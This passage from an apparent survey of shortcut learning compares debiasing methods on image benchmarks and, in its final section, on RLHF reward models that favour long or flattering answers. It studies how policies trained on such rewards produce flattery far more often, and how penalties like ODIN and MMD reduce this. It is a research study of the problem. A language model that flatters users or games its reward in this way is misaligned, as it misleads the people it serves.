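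Waterbirds may also be too close to solved to rank the best methods. For a reference score, Liu and colleagues removed the backgrounds and then trained and tested an ERM network on the birds alone, which gave 85.6% worst-group accuracy. JTT, group DRO, reweighting and DFR all scored higher with the backgrounds present, and Liu and colleagues suspect that researchers have overfitted the benchmark. The 85.6% may not be a true ceiling, however, because class imbalance may have lowered it. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so an ERM network still favours landbirds when there is no background, while methods that balance the groups also correct this imbalance.

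Worst-group accuracy on Colored MNIST is also close to its ceiling of about 75% when colour and label agree in 80% of images, with SCER at 73.6%, reweighting at 73.4% and group DRO at 73.1%. The methods are easier to tell apart when minority examples are scarce, and easier still when there are none. With 99% agreement, when the smallest group had 138 images, SCER scored 56.0 ± 2.2%, resampling 45.4 ± 10.0% and group DRO 38.7 ± 0.8%.

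### Training without minority examples

The Waterbirds-100% training set contains only 1,101 waterbirds over water and 3,694 landbirds over land. Reweighting can balance the two kinds of bird, but every waterbird is still over water. Liu and colleagues found that reweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 46.4% with ERM to 56.4%. This gain probably comes from the class balance.

Spawrious shows the problem even more clearly. It consists of pictures of four dog breeds in six settings. In the variant called many-to-many hard, bulldogs and dachshunds appear in dirt and jungle in training, while corgis and labradors appear on beaches and in snow. The test set swaps the settings between the two pairs. A network can use the setting to tell the pairs apart and needs to look at the dog only to choose within a pair. All eight training groups contain 3,168 images, so reweighting gives every image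 the same weight and is identical to ERM. Their scores agree to the last digit in all three many-to-many variants:

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds-100% | Spawrious, easy | Spawrious, medium | Spawrious, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 46.4 ± 6.9 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 52.7 ± 2.9 | 50.7 ± 1.0 |
| JTT | no | 61.3 ± 5.5 | 71.2 ± 2.0 | 49.7 ± 3.5 | 45.2 ± 1.8 |
| GALS | no | 55.0 ± 5.5 | 74.0 ± 4.8 | 44.9 ± 0.3 | 46.9 ± 2.4 |
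| CnC | no | 62.1 ± 0.9 | 82.8 ± 2.1 | 62.5 ± 5.2 | 78.7 ± 4.9 |
| SupER | no | 79.7 ± 1.7 | 87.4 ± 1.3 | 83.4 ± 2.3 | 79.9 ± 4.7 |
| Reweighting | yes | 56.4 ± 2.3 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 52.7 ± 2.9 | 50.7 ± 1.0 |
| IRM | yes | 57.0 ± 5.4 | 77.9 ± 3.7 | 57.1 ± 2.9 | 50.7 ± 1.1 |
| Group DRO | yes | 56.5 ± 1.4 | 74.3 ± 0.9 | 55.7 ± 1.4 | 49.9 ± 0.8 |
| DFR | yes | 48.2 ± 0.4 | 76.4 ± 1.9 | 58.7 ± 2.2 | 54.1 ± 2.2 |

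(GALS is another method that uses a vision-language model. CnC trains twice, like JTT, but its second stage uses contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of some images together and pushes others apart.)

SupER's lead of 17.6 points on Waterbirds-100% is far larger than the variation between runs, probably because CLIP supplies information about where the bird is. Access to a vision-language model is not enough by itself, though, since GALS also uses one and scored only 55.0%. The quality of the prompt matters too, as replacing "a dog" with a prompt about animals lowered worst-group accuracy on Spawrious by an average of 4.8 points. A developer who can remove the backgrounds from images may not need a penalty, because ERM on such images reached 83.0% on Waterbirds-100%, three points more than SupER.

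On the hard variant of Spawrious, SupER leads CnC by only 1.2 points, well within the variation between runs. Liu and colleagues report a gain of 25.8 points, but their main table for Spawrious includes only ERM and methods with group labels, and CnC appears only in their full results. On the easiest of the one-to-one variants, in which each breed has its own setting, CnC beats SupER by 90.0% to 82.7%. SupER still has the higher average over all six variants, at 82.9% compared with 78.1%, and it leads by 21 points on the medium many-to-many variant.

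Only the training set of Waterbirds-100% lacks minority examples. The validation set contains 133 waterbirds over land and 466 landbirds over water, and Liu and colleagues stopped SupER's training when worst-group accuracy on this set was highest. They argue that the method needs no group labels and that they used this rule only to match earlier work. But DFR could use the same images, and its score of 48.2%, barely above ERM's, suggests that its balanced data did not include them. DFR might do much better with them, since Kirichenko and colleagues' network had learned to recognise the birds without minority examples.

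The same applies to a different version of MetaShift, on which Liu and colleagues report a lead of 11.9 points. All the test animals are on shelves, a setting that never occurs in training. The validation set is 34 cats and 47 dogs on shelves, taken from the test data, so every method that uses it is tuned with images from that setting.

SITAR faced a stricter test, because Pal and colleagues removed the minority groups from the validation set as well. They trained small networks on images of 64 by 64 pixels, so their scores are not comparable with those of SupER. These are the worst-group accuracies:

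| Method | CelebA, blond hair | CelebA, attractiveness | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.5 ± 4.3 | 15.3 ± 1.3 | 23.9 ± 2.1 |
| JTT | 26.3 ± 0.9 | 20.9 ± 3.1 | 18.8 ± 6.6 |
| Chroma-VAE | 54.4 | 53.1 | 11.2 ± 2.7 |
| SITAR | 58.9 ± 2.5 | 61.0 ± 1.7 | 31.0 ± 1.8 |

In the second task, the label is whether annotators rated a face attractive, and the shortcut is a smile. Chroma-VAE also uses a variational autoencoder, but it tries to confine the shortcut to one part of the code and then discards that part. SITAR makes large gains over ERM on CelebA without using attribute labels at any stage. On Waterbirds, however, a worst-group accuracy of 31% is below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the classifier still relies on the background. Pal and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder's difficulty in isolating something as varied as a background in a few parts of the code.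 This agrees with Locatello and colleagues' warning that separating factors without labels depends on suitable assumptions about the data.

SITAR was also tested on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue slides whose staining differs between hospitals. On slides from hospitals absent from training, accuracy was 83.3 ± 2.1% with SITAR and 81.6 ± 0.6% with ERM, a difference smaller than SITAR's variation between runs.

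SCER can help when only one group is missing. Its developers tested it on Colored MNIST with one of the four combinations of label and colour removed. SCER reached a worst-group accuracy of 59.6 ± 1.0%, compared with 44.1 ± 6.2% for group DRO, 16.3 ± 13.0% for resampling and 9.7 ± 5.4% for ERM. Digits with the other label still appear in both colours, so the network can learn from them how colour changes the embeddings. SCER's theory assumes that colour has the same effect on both classes, which would let the penalty work for the missing group too. If both minority groups were missing, neither class would appear in both colours, and the penalty could not identify the spurious direction.

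## Re-evaluations under common tuning

Published scores for the same baseline often differ by more than a new method's lead, as the three JTT scores on Waterbirds showed. Even the ranking of methods can depend on the source. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) takes its baseline scores from earlier papers, and in its table group DRO leads last-layer retraining (DFR) by 2.4 points on CelebA. In the scores that SCER's developers copied, DFR leads by 1.4 points. To avoid this problem, some researchers retrain every method with the same networks, data splits and tuning budget.

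### DomainBed and the choice of a selection rule

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, applied a common tuning procedure to methods that train on several environments and must then work in a new one. Their testbed, DomainBed, covered seven image datasets and nine algorithms, including ERM, IRM, group DRO and four methods that match feature distributions across environments (MMD, CORAL, DANN and a class-conditional DANN). They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and test environment and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

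They conclude that carefully implemented ERM, with a modern network and data augmentation, performs as well as the state of the art on all the datasets. On four of them they also list the best average accuracy that earlier papers had reported:

| Dataset | Best earlier result | ERM in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% |

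Some of this lead may come from the network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the photographic datasets, whereas most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used the smaller ResNet-18. The table therefore shows that an improved implementation can raise results as much as a new algorithm can, but not that ERM is a better objective.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete until its developers say how to choose its settings. They compared three rules:

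- Choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments.
- Leave out one training environment at a time, and choose the settings with the highest average accuracy on the environments left out.
- Choose the model with the highest accuracy on data from the test environment. They call this an oracle and don't consider it a valid way to benchmark, so they limited it to 20 queries per algorithm and ruled out early stopping.

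On the original Colored MNIST task, only the oracle rule favours the invariant classifier, which uses only the digit's shape, over one that follows colour. The colour classifier scores 85% on held-out training data and the shape classifier at most 75%, so the first rule rejects the invariant classifier even if IRM has found it. Leaving out one environment doesn't help, because colour still scores 80% or 90% on that environment, and IRM then has only one training environment, with no other to compare it with.

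DomainBed is weak evidence about shortcuts for another reason. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes how images look but probably has little to do with how images relate to labels. These datasets mainly test whether a network can handle an unfamiliar style. The study also measured average accuracy in the new environment rather than accuracy on the worst group. Its version of group DRO used whole environments as groups, so the method could keep a shortcut that helps in all of them.

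### Balancing the data and retraining the last layer

Idrissi and colleagues observed that the popular worst-group datasets are heavily imbalanced, and found that simple balancing matched the best methods of 2021. They therefore called for closer scrutiny of both the benchmarks and the methods. Balancing the groups needs the same labels as an MMD penalty on a known attribute, so it is a natural baseline for such a penalty and harder to beat than ERM.

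A method may raise worst-group accuracy because the network learns better features or because its final layer makes better use of the same ones. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) examined this question in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, summarise that work as showing that even ERM can produce robust features when combined with selective reweighting. This fits the earlier finding that ERM networks on Waterbirds recognise birds well once the background is grey. If the features are already good, a penalty on the representation has less to improve, and a developer can get much of the benefit by refitting the final layer.

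### Twenty algorithms and four kinds of shift

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a larger benchmark that tests whether the best method depends on how the training data differ from the test data. It covers 20 algorithms and 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, with more than 10,000 trained models.

They start by writing a classifier's prediction as a product. Let $x_{\text{core}}$ be the core features, $a$ the attribute and $y$ the label:

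$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which should stay the same on new data. The other two depend on how common each attribute and each label is, so they can change.

In the Waterbirds training set, for example, 23.2% of the images show waterbirds. A water background appears behind 95% of waterbirds but only 25.9% of all birds. Suppose a bird is too blurred to identify, so the core features provide no information about its class and the first factor is 1. Over water, the second factor is 3.67 and the probability of a waterbird is 85%. Over land, the second factor is 0.068 and the probability is 1.6%.

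Yang and colleagues distinguish four basic kinds of shift and list which ones occur in each dataset:

| Kind of shift | What is unusual about the training data | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | the attribute predicts the label | Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift, CXRMultisite |
| Attribute imbalance | some attribute values are rare | Waterbirds, NICO++, MultiNLI, CivilComments, MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, CXRMultisite |
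| Class imbalance | some labels are rare | Waterbirds, CelebA, NICO++, CivilComments, MIMICNotes, CheXpert, CXRMultisite |
| Attribute generalisation | some attribute values are missing | ImageNetBG, NICO++, Living17 |

"Change is Hard: A Closer Look at Subpopulation Shift" reports that existing algorithms improve robustness to some types of subpopulation shift but not others. Only four of its 12 datasets contain what it classifies as a spurious correlation, so an average over all 12 is a poor measure of how well a method removes shortcuts. MultiNLI is not among the four, although other researchers treat its negation words as a standard example of a shortcut.

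Penalties did not do well on the benchmark. In the scores that SCER's developers copied from it, reweighting had higher worst-group accuracy than IRM on all four datasets and higher than the MMD penalty on three.

Yang and colleagues also found that choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class is surprisingly effective and requires no group labels. How well this works should depend on the validation set. A classifier that uses only the background gets 95% of each class right on data with the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set, so the rule would not detect the shortcut. It gets about 50% of each class right on the Waterbirds validation set, where each kind of bird appears equally often over land and water. Although the rule itself doesn't use group labels, someone needed them to balance that set.

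Yang and colleagues also report a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and other measures, such as worst-case precision. Precision is the share of predictions for a class that are correct. The trade-off can arise in the CelebA test set, which has 180 blond men and 7,535 men with other hair colours. A classifier that is right for 90% of each group labels 162 blond men and about 750 other men as blond, so only 18% of the men it calls blond are blond. A more cautious classifier that is right for 40% of blond men and 99% of other men raises that share to 49%. Its worst-group accuracy is 50 points lower, but a user who acts on each "blond" prediction might prefer it.

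### Corrections with only eight minority examples

In a more recent comparison, a penalty did better than group DRO. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender tested five ways to correct a network that has already learned a shortcut. To imitate medical applications, where data are scarce, they mostly used training sets of 800 images and validation sets of 200. Each minority group had eight training images and two validation images.

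They used five image tasks:

- **Squares:** the label is the brightness of a small square, and the attribute is the brightness of the background.
- **Smiling:** the label is whether a celebrity is smiling, and the attribute is the opacity of an added watermark.
- **Blond:** the label is hair colour, and the attribute is gender.
- **Camelyon17:** the label is whether tissue contains a tumour, and the attribute is the hospital, which affects the colour of the slide.
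- **Follicles:** the label is the maturity of an ovarian follicle, and the attribute is its size.

Each of the first four tasks has two versions. In the symmetric version, 98% of each class has its usual attribute value, so there are two minority groups. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the attribute values, and only the other class has a minority group. Follicles keeps its natural proportions and has 1,507 images.

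The penalty, RR-ClArC, discourages the network from responding to the direction that represents the shortcut inside one of its layers. Let $a$ be the layer's output for an image and $q$ the binary attribute. One way to find the direction is

$$v = \frac{\text{cov}(a, q)}{\text{var}(q)}$$

For a binary attribute, this is the average output with the attribute minus the average output without it. Delzer and Bender calculate it from images of a single class, because the direction would otherwise include core features that are correlated with the attribute. Training then adds

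$$\lambda\,\big(\nabla_a [m \cdot f(a)] \cdot v\big)^2$$

where $f$ is the part of the network above that layer and $m$ contains a weight for each class. The penalty is large if a small step along $v$ would change the output. If $f$ is linear with a single output and weights $w$, and $m$ is 1, the penalty is simply $\lambda (w \cdot v)^2$.

A related method, P-ClArC, projects the direction out of the layer's output. The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), generates altered images that change the network's decision. A teacher checks whether the true class has also changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label, which enlarges the minority groups.

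These are the worst-group accuracies when the methods that need group labels receive the true ones, in per cent:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR | P-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 53.6 | 50.3 | 4.8 | 37.3 | 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 81.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 63.0 | 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 32.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 | 27.6 | 51.2 |
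| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 65.4 | 42.7 | 1.5 | 14.3 | 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 55.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 | 38.8 | 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 66.1 | 43.0 | 41.8 | 55.8 | 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 68.7 | 53.9 | 23.0 | 62.6 | 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 54.9 | 75.6 | 60.5 | 65.3 | 36.2 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

RR-ClArC beats group DRO on seven of the nine datasets, ties on Follicles and loses by 21 points on asymmetric Camelyon17. Its average is 60.5%, compared with 48.4% for group DRO and 35.8% for DFR. Most of its leads are over 14 points, but Delzer and Bender corrected only one network per dataset and report no variation between runs. The tie on Follicles is weak evidence because the dataset has 117 small growing follicles and 93 of them are in the training set, leaving at most 24 for testing. A single image therefore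 changes that group's accuracy by at least four points.

The set-up put the two older methods at a disadvantage. Developers normally use group DRO to train a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that in most cases already classified every training image correctly. The loss was therefore close to zero, which left group DRO little to reduce. DFR had the same problem, because it refitted the last layer on images that the network had already seen, usually 32 of them. Its inventors recommend held-out data, and Delzer and Bender acknowledge that reusing training images probably made DFR less effective. On Follicles, where it had 93 images per group and the network had not fitted them all, DFR scored highest.

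CFKD's high average of 63.4% also needs qualification. Bender helped to develop the method, and the teacher in these experiments, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on data with groups of equal size. It therefore gave CFKD information from many more minority examples than the other methods had.

### Estimated group labels and two validation images

Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with estimated group labels. They used SpRAy, a technique that makes a heatmap of the features that influenced each prediction and groups similar heatmaps together. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they marked the clusters by hand. They obtained usable labels for five of the nine datasets, with these worst-group accuracies:

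| Dataset | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR | P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 75.2 | 49.0 | 5.0 | 39.7 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 73.8 | 56.0 | 45.2 | 32.2 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 12.6 | 40.8 | 18.8 | 34.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 34.7 | 38.6 | 57.5 | 32.2 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 45.8 | 59.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The penalty now beats group DRO only on Squares, where the shortcut is very simple. On Camelyon17 and Follicles, the network performs worse with the penalty than it did before correction.

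Wrong labels can't explain all the differences between the two tables. On symmetric Squares, SpRAy's labels were almost perfect, yet RR-ClArC's score rose by 22 points. On symmetric Smiling, only 20% of the images that SpRAy placed in one of the minority groups belonged there, but group DRO improved from 4.8% to 40.8%. Delzer and Bender suspect that the validation set, which had two images for each minority group, is another cause.

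A validation set with only four minority images is unreliable. A corrected network that is right on half of all minority images has a 1 in 16 chance of classifying all four correctly. If a developer tries 20 such networks and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one classifies all four correctly is 72%.

This problem is worse for RR-ClArC because it has more settings. Delzer and Bender had to choose the layer, how to calculate the direction, the form of the penalty and a weight between 0.1 and $10^7$. For group DRO, they tuned only the weight decay. Small changes in RR-ClArC's settings could greatly change the result, and good settings for one dataset often failed on another. On symmetric Smiling with estimated labels, one of the 20 networks with the best validation scores did about as well on test data as the best network trained with true labels. The penalty had worked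 despite the noisy labels, but Delzer and Bender chose a different network based on its validation score.

### When the minority group itself changes

Group DRO prepares a network for changes in the groups' proportions, but it assumes that each group's training images are typical of that group. Jo and colleagues point out that a small minority group may not represent its population well. They created three tests in which the minority group itself changes:

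- In Colored MNIST, red digits with the label 1 are upright in training and rotated by 90° in testing.
- In Waterbirds, the waterbirds over land are waterfowl such as mallards in training and seabirds such as gulls in testing.
- In CelebA, the blond men have no glasses in training and wear glasses in testing.

They compared methods that use group labels, including LISA, which trains on mixtures of images, and a new method of their own. These are the worst-group accuracies over three runs, in per cent:

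| Method | Colored MNIST, usual | Colored MNIST, changed | CelebA, usual | CelebA, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 73.1 ± 0.3 | 65.9 ± 8.2 | 89.3 ± 1.3 | 59.8 ± 3.2 |
| LISA | 73.3 ± 0.2 | 42.9 ± 10.0 | 89.3 ± 1.1 | 60.6 ± 1.1 |
| DFR | 59.8 ± 0.4 | 28.0 ± 4.9 | 80.7 ± 2.4 | 50.3 ± 3.5 |
| PDE | 72.6 ± 0.7 | 65.3 ± 11.1 | 91.0 ± 0.4 | 56.3 ± 11.2 |
| New method | 73.6 ± 0.3 | 71.8 ± 2.8 | 90.4 ± 0.3 | 72.1 ± 2.0 |

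On the usual CelebA data, group DRO and the new method are about a point apart. When the blond men wear glasses, the gap grows to 12 points and every method loses at least 18 points. DFR might do better with a retraining set that includes men with glasses, but here it used only training data.

The new method extends group DRO by assuming that each image's features could shift slightly in the most harmful direction. For small shifts, this amounts to adding a penalty to each example's loss:

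$$\ell + \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}\, \big\lVert \nabla_z \ell \big\rVert$$

where $z$ is the feature vector before the final layer, $n_g$ is the size of the group and $\epsilon$ is a setting. The penalty is heavier for small groups. On the original Waterbirds training set, its weight for waterbirds over land is about eight times its weight for landbirds over land. It penalises sensitivity in every direction, so unlike RR-ClArC it needs no direction for the shortcut.

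Group DRO unexpectedly scored higher on the changed Waterbirds data (91.7%) than on the original data (90.6%). Jo and colleagues attribute this to three species of landbird that the original dataset labels as waterbirds. With correct labels, group DRO reached 94.1% on the original version, a gain of 3.5 points, which is larger than most leads reported on Waterbirds.

Jo and colleagues did not test any MMD or disentanglement penalty, but the theory gives little reason to expect one to do better. Makar and colleagues' weighted penalty, for example, relies on images within each group looking the same in training and test data. A penalty on gender can stop a network from using gender to predict hair colour, but it does not teach the network to recognise blond hair on a man with glasses.

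### Whether pooled benchmarks treat penalties fairly

Penalties usually look better in their developers' experiments than in DomainBed or *Change is Hard*. Developers tend to choose datasets with a shortcut that suits their method, and they know which settings work. A common protocol removes these advantages and tunes ERM and reweighting as carefully as the penalties.

A fixed tuning budget also favours methods with few settings. Suppose a penalty weight can lie anywhere across eight orders of magnitude and works within only one of them. With 20 random tries, the chance of finding a useful weight is 93%. If the method has another setting that works for only a quarter of its values, the chance that at least one try gets both right falls to 47%. ERM and reweighting have fewer settings, and developers already know good defaults for most of them. Developers have limited budgets too, so penalties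 are also at a disadvantage in practice.

Defenders of penalties can reply that these benchmarks often apply the wrong constraint. Kaur and colleagues proved that any method applying the same independence constraint to every dataset must fail on some of them. The MMD penalty's very low score on CelebA, where plain independence from gender conflicts with the task, supports this reply, as does the presence of a spurious correlation in only four of the 12 datasets in *Change is Hard*.

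The reply is less convincing for DomainBed. If the environment changes only the style of the images, the core features are independent of it, and unconditional independence is a valid constraint. MMD should then not hurt performance and might improve it, yet ERM performed as well as the specialised methods. The constraint could still be wrong if the environments contain different proportions of each class or different kinds of object.

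Neither benchmark tested the weighted penalty of Makar and colleagues or a method that, like CACM, chooses its constraint from the causal graph. The closest method tested was RR-ClArC, which takes the label into account by finding the shortcut's direction within a single class. With true group labels, it beat group DRO on most datasets, although group DRO was at a disadvantage. With estimated labels, its lead largely disappeared. A well-chosen constraint may therefore help developers who know their shortcut and have labels for it. But developers who don't know which kind of shift to expect cannot choose the constraint reliably, so a pooled benchmark is a fair test for them.

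## Reward models for language models: penalties against length and flattery

Developers know some of the shortcuts of language models in advance. When annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, they tend to prefer the longer one and may favour one that flatters them. A reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers. The developer then trains the language model, called the policy, to produce answers with high scores. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

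If annotators prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ for prompt $x$, the reward model $r$ has the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. This is a classification task, so the terms used for images carry over. If the spurious attribute is which answer is longer, the minority examples are the pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter answer.

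Training the policy makes the shortcut more harmful. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues describe the mechanism in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). RLHF usually adds a cost, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy under this objective is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose 10% of the reference policy's answers flatter the user, and flattery adds 0.5 to the score of an otherwise equal answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^5 \approx 148$, which raises the share of flattering answers to 94%. An image classifier that relies on a shortcut fails on the minority examples in its input, whereas a policy trained on a flawed reward produces more answers that contain the shortcut.

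### ODIN: a separate head for length

An early defence resembles the split representation from the theory of disentanglement losses. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two linear output heads on shared features, one for quality ($r_Q$) and one for length ($r_L$). The ranking loss uses the sum of the two scores. A second term, with $L$ for the number of tokens in the answer and $\rho$ for the correlation within a batch, separates them:

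$$\big|\rho(r_Q, L)\big| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

The second loss term pushes the length head's output to correlate with response length and the quality head's output to have no correlation with it. A third term, $|W_Q W_L^\top|$, pushes the two heads' weight vectors towards orthogonality. Chen and colleagues set the weights of both extra terms to 1 and dropped the length head before training the policy. Length needs no human labels, because a program can count tokens.

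Chen and colleagues trained on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written and human-ranked conversations. In 66% of the test pairs, annotators preferred the longer answer. The accuracy for each kind of pair was:

| Reward model | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| With the length term | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| With the length and orthogonality terms | 82.4% | 45.4% |

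The right-hand column is effectively worst-group accuracy, which most reward-model studies don't report, giving win rates or measures of bias instead. ODIN raised worst-group accuracy by six points, but it stayed below the 50% expected from guessing. The unweighted average of the two columns rose by less than a point, so the penalty mostly replaced errors on one kind of pair with errors on the other.

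These accuracies also imply that ODIN's quality head scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. Yet the quality head's scores had a correlation of only −0.03 with length. Both can be true because the correlation pools answers to different prompts. If prompts that get longer answers also tend to get lower scores, this can cancel out higher scores for longer answers to the same prompt.

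Chen and colleagues compared the trained policies by their best win scores at each average answer length, with GPT-4 as the judge. ODIN's policies scored higher than the baselines from 210 tokens upwards, although the researchers tried more settings for the baselines. Eight college students also preferred ODIN's answers to baseline answers of similar length.

### An MMD penalty across attribute bins

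ODIN handles one attribute through a correlation. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, use the MMD penalty on several, starting from the definition of counterfactual invariance. They sort answers into $M$ bins by the spurious attribute, such as length, and add

$$\lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

to the ranking loss. Their text describes the penalty as acting on the model's internal representation, but the printed objective compares the distributions of the rewards. A conditional variant applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers.

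For length, Wang and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30 bins and penalty weights from 0.1 to 100. With 30 bins, there are 435 pairs of bins to compare. A batch of 128 answer pairs has 256 answers, or about nine per bin if they are spread evenly, so each comparison is rough.

#### Flattery

In the flattery experiment, they put "Yes, you are right." in front of the preferred answer with 80% probability and in front of the rejected one with 20%. They then trained a policy on each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test prompt. These are the shares of prompts for which all 50 answers contained the phrase:

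| Reward model | All 50 answers contain the phrase |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

The order fits the theory of causal constraints, under which the conditional penalty is the right one here because the researchers placed the phrase based on which answer was preferred.

The size of the improvement is hard to interpret. If every answer independently had a 97% chance of containing the phrase, only 22% of prompts would have it in all 50 answers, so a policy could score about as well as the best one here while using the phrase in 97% of its answers. The prompt template also has the user suggest the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right" was true. The experiment therefore tests whether a penalty can suppress a verbal habit, but doesn't test whether it stops a model from agreeing with mistakes.

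#### Length, concepts and demographic groups

On length, Wang and colleagues report that policies trained with either penalty had better win rates than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. Reward models with larger penalty weights also ranked shorter answers higher. They show these results only as plots.

For concept bias, they filtered film, restaurant and shoe reviews so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The policy had to classify each review as positive or negative. The table averages their results over three concepts per dataset. Bias is the size of the policy's tendency to favour one answer when the concept appears, and accuracy is for reviews that mention it:

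| Dataset | Ordinary: bias, accuracy | Unconditional: bias, accuracy | Conditional: bias, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 13.9, 70.1% | 3.8, 97.7% | 0.6, 98.6% |
| IMDB | 18.2, 73.9% | 11.7, 88.0% | 6.2, 57.6% |
| Amazon | 9.9, 67.0% | 2.3, 65.3% | 1.8, 82.4% |

The conditional penalty left the least bias on every dataset, but on IMDB it lowered accuracy by 16 points, leaving it not far above chance. A developer who looked only at the bias measure would still have chosen it. On Yelp, accuracy rose by 28 points, but the ordinary baseline seems weak, given that both penalised models reached about 98%.

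The demographic experiment sorted comparisons that mentioned age, gender or race into 60 bins. On a test of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether someone should get priority for a transplant, the average effect of demographic attributes fell from 0.121 with the ordinary reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. Most of the improvement came from questions that only hinted at race and gender through a name; the effects were already small when the question stated them. Win rates against the ordinary model's policy changed little.

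### A rerun by developers of a rival method

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, retrained both penalties as baselines for their own method, CausalRM. One test used solutions to maths problems, with length as the known shortcut. The other used dialogue in which they planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" mostly in preferred answers. These are the shares of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly:

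| Reward model | Maths | Maths, new datasets | Planted phrase | Planted phrase, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| ODIN | 68.8% | 83.2% | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| MMD penalty | 69.3% | 83.6% | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 70.6% | 61.2% |

The gains of seven to eight points on the planted phrase are fairly good evidence that ODIN and the MMD penalty both work on a simple, known shortcut, because the researchers who reported them have a competing method and little reason to overstate the results. On maths, the gains are at most 1.4 points. The MMD baseline is probably a reimplementation, since *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) left Wang and colleagues' method out of its own comparison on the grounds that the code was not public.

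These accuracies are averages too. In the planted-phrase test, each answer had a 30% chance of containing the phrase. If the draws were independent, 21% of pairs had the phrase in the rejected answer alone. Accuracy on those pairs would show most clearly whether a reward model still relied on the phrase.

CausalRM needs no attribute labels. It splits the features into two codes and predicts the reward only from the first. An adversary is trained to predict the annotators' preference from the second code, and a gradient reversal layer trains the encoder to prevent this. This removes preference information from the code that the reward head doesn't use, whereas the adversaries described earlier remove the attribute from the classifier's input. If length predicts preference in the training data, the adversarial term doesn't keep length out of the first code. A separate term limits how much information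 the first code holds, but it doesn't target length specifically.

CausalRM nevertheless reduced sensitivity to length. Yang and colleagues averaged the rewards of correct maths solutions within length bins. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN. Without the adversary, CausalRM's rose to 0.13, so the adversary helps, although the reason isn't clear from the objective.

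None of the studies by Chen, Wang, Yang and their colleagues uses group DRO or IRM as a baseline. Group DRO would be easy to try on length bias, since a program can group the pairs by whether annotators preferred the longer answer.

### Changing the data instead

A developer can also add training pairs that break the link between the shortcut and the label. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this without naming any shortcut. Their method, Crome, has a language model list the qualities that should determine the reward for a prompt, such as factual accuracy, and then makes two kinds of pair:

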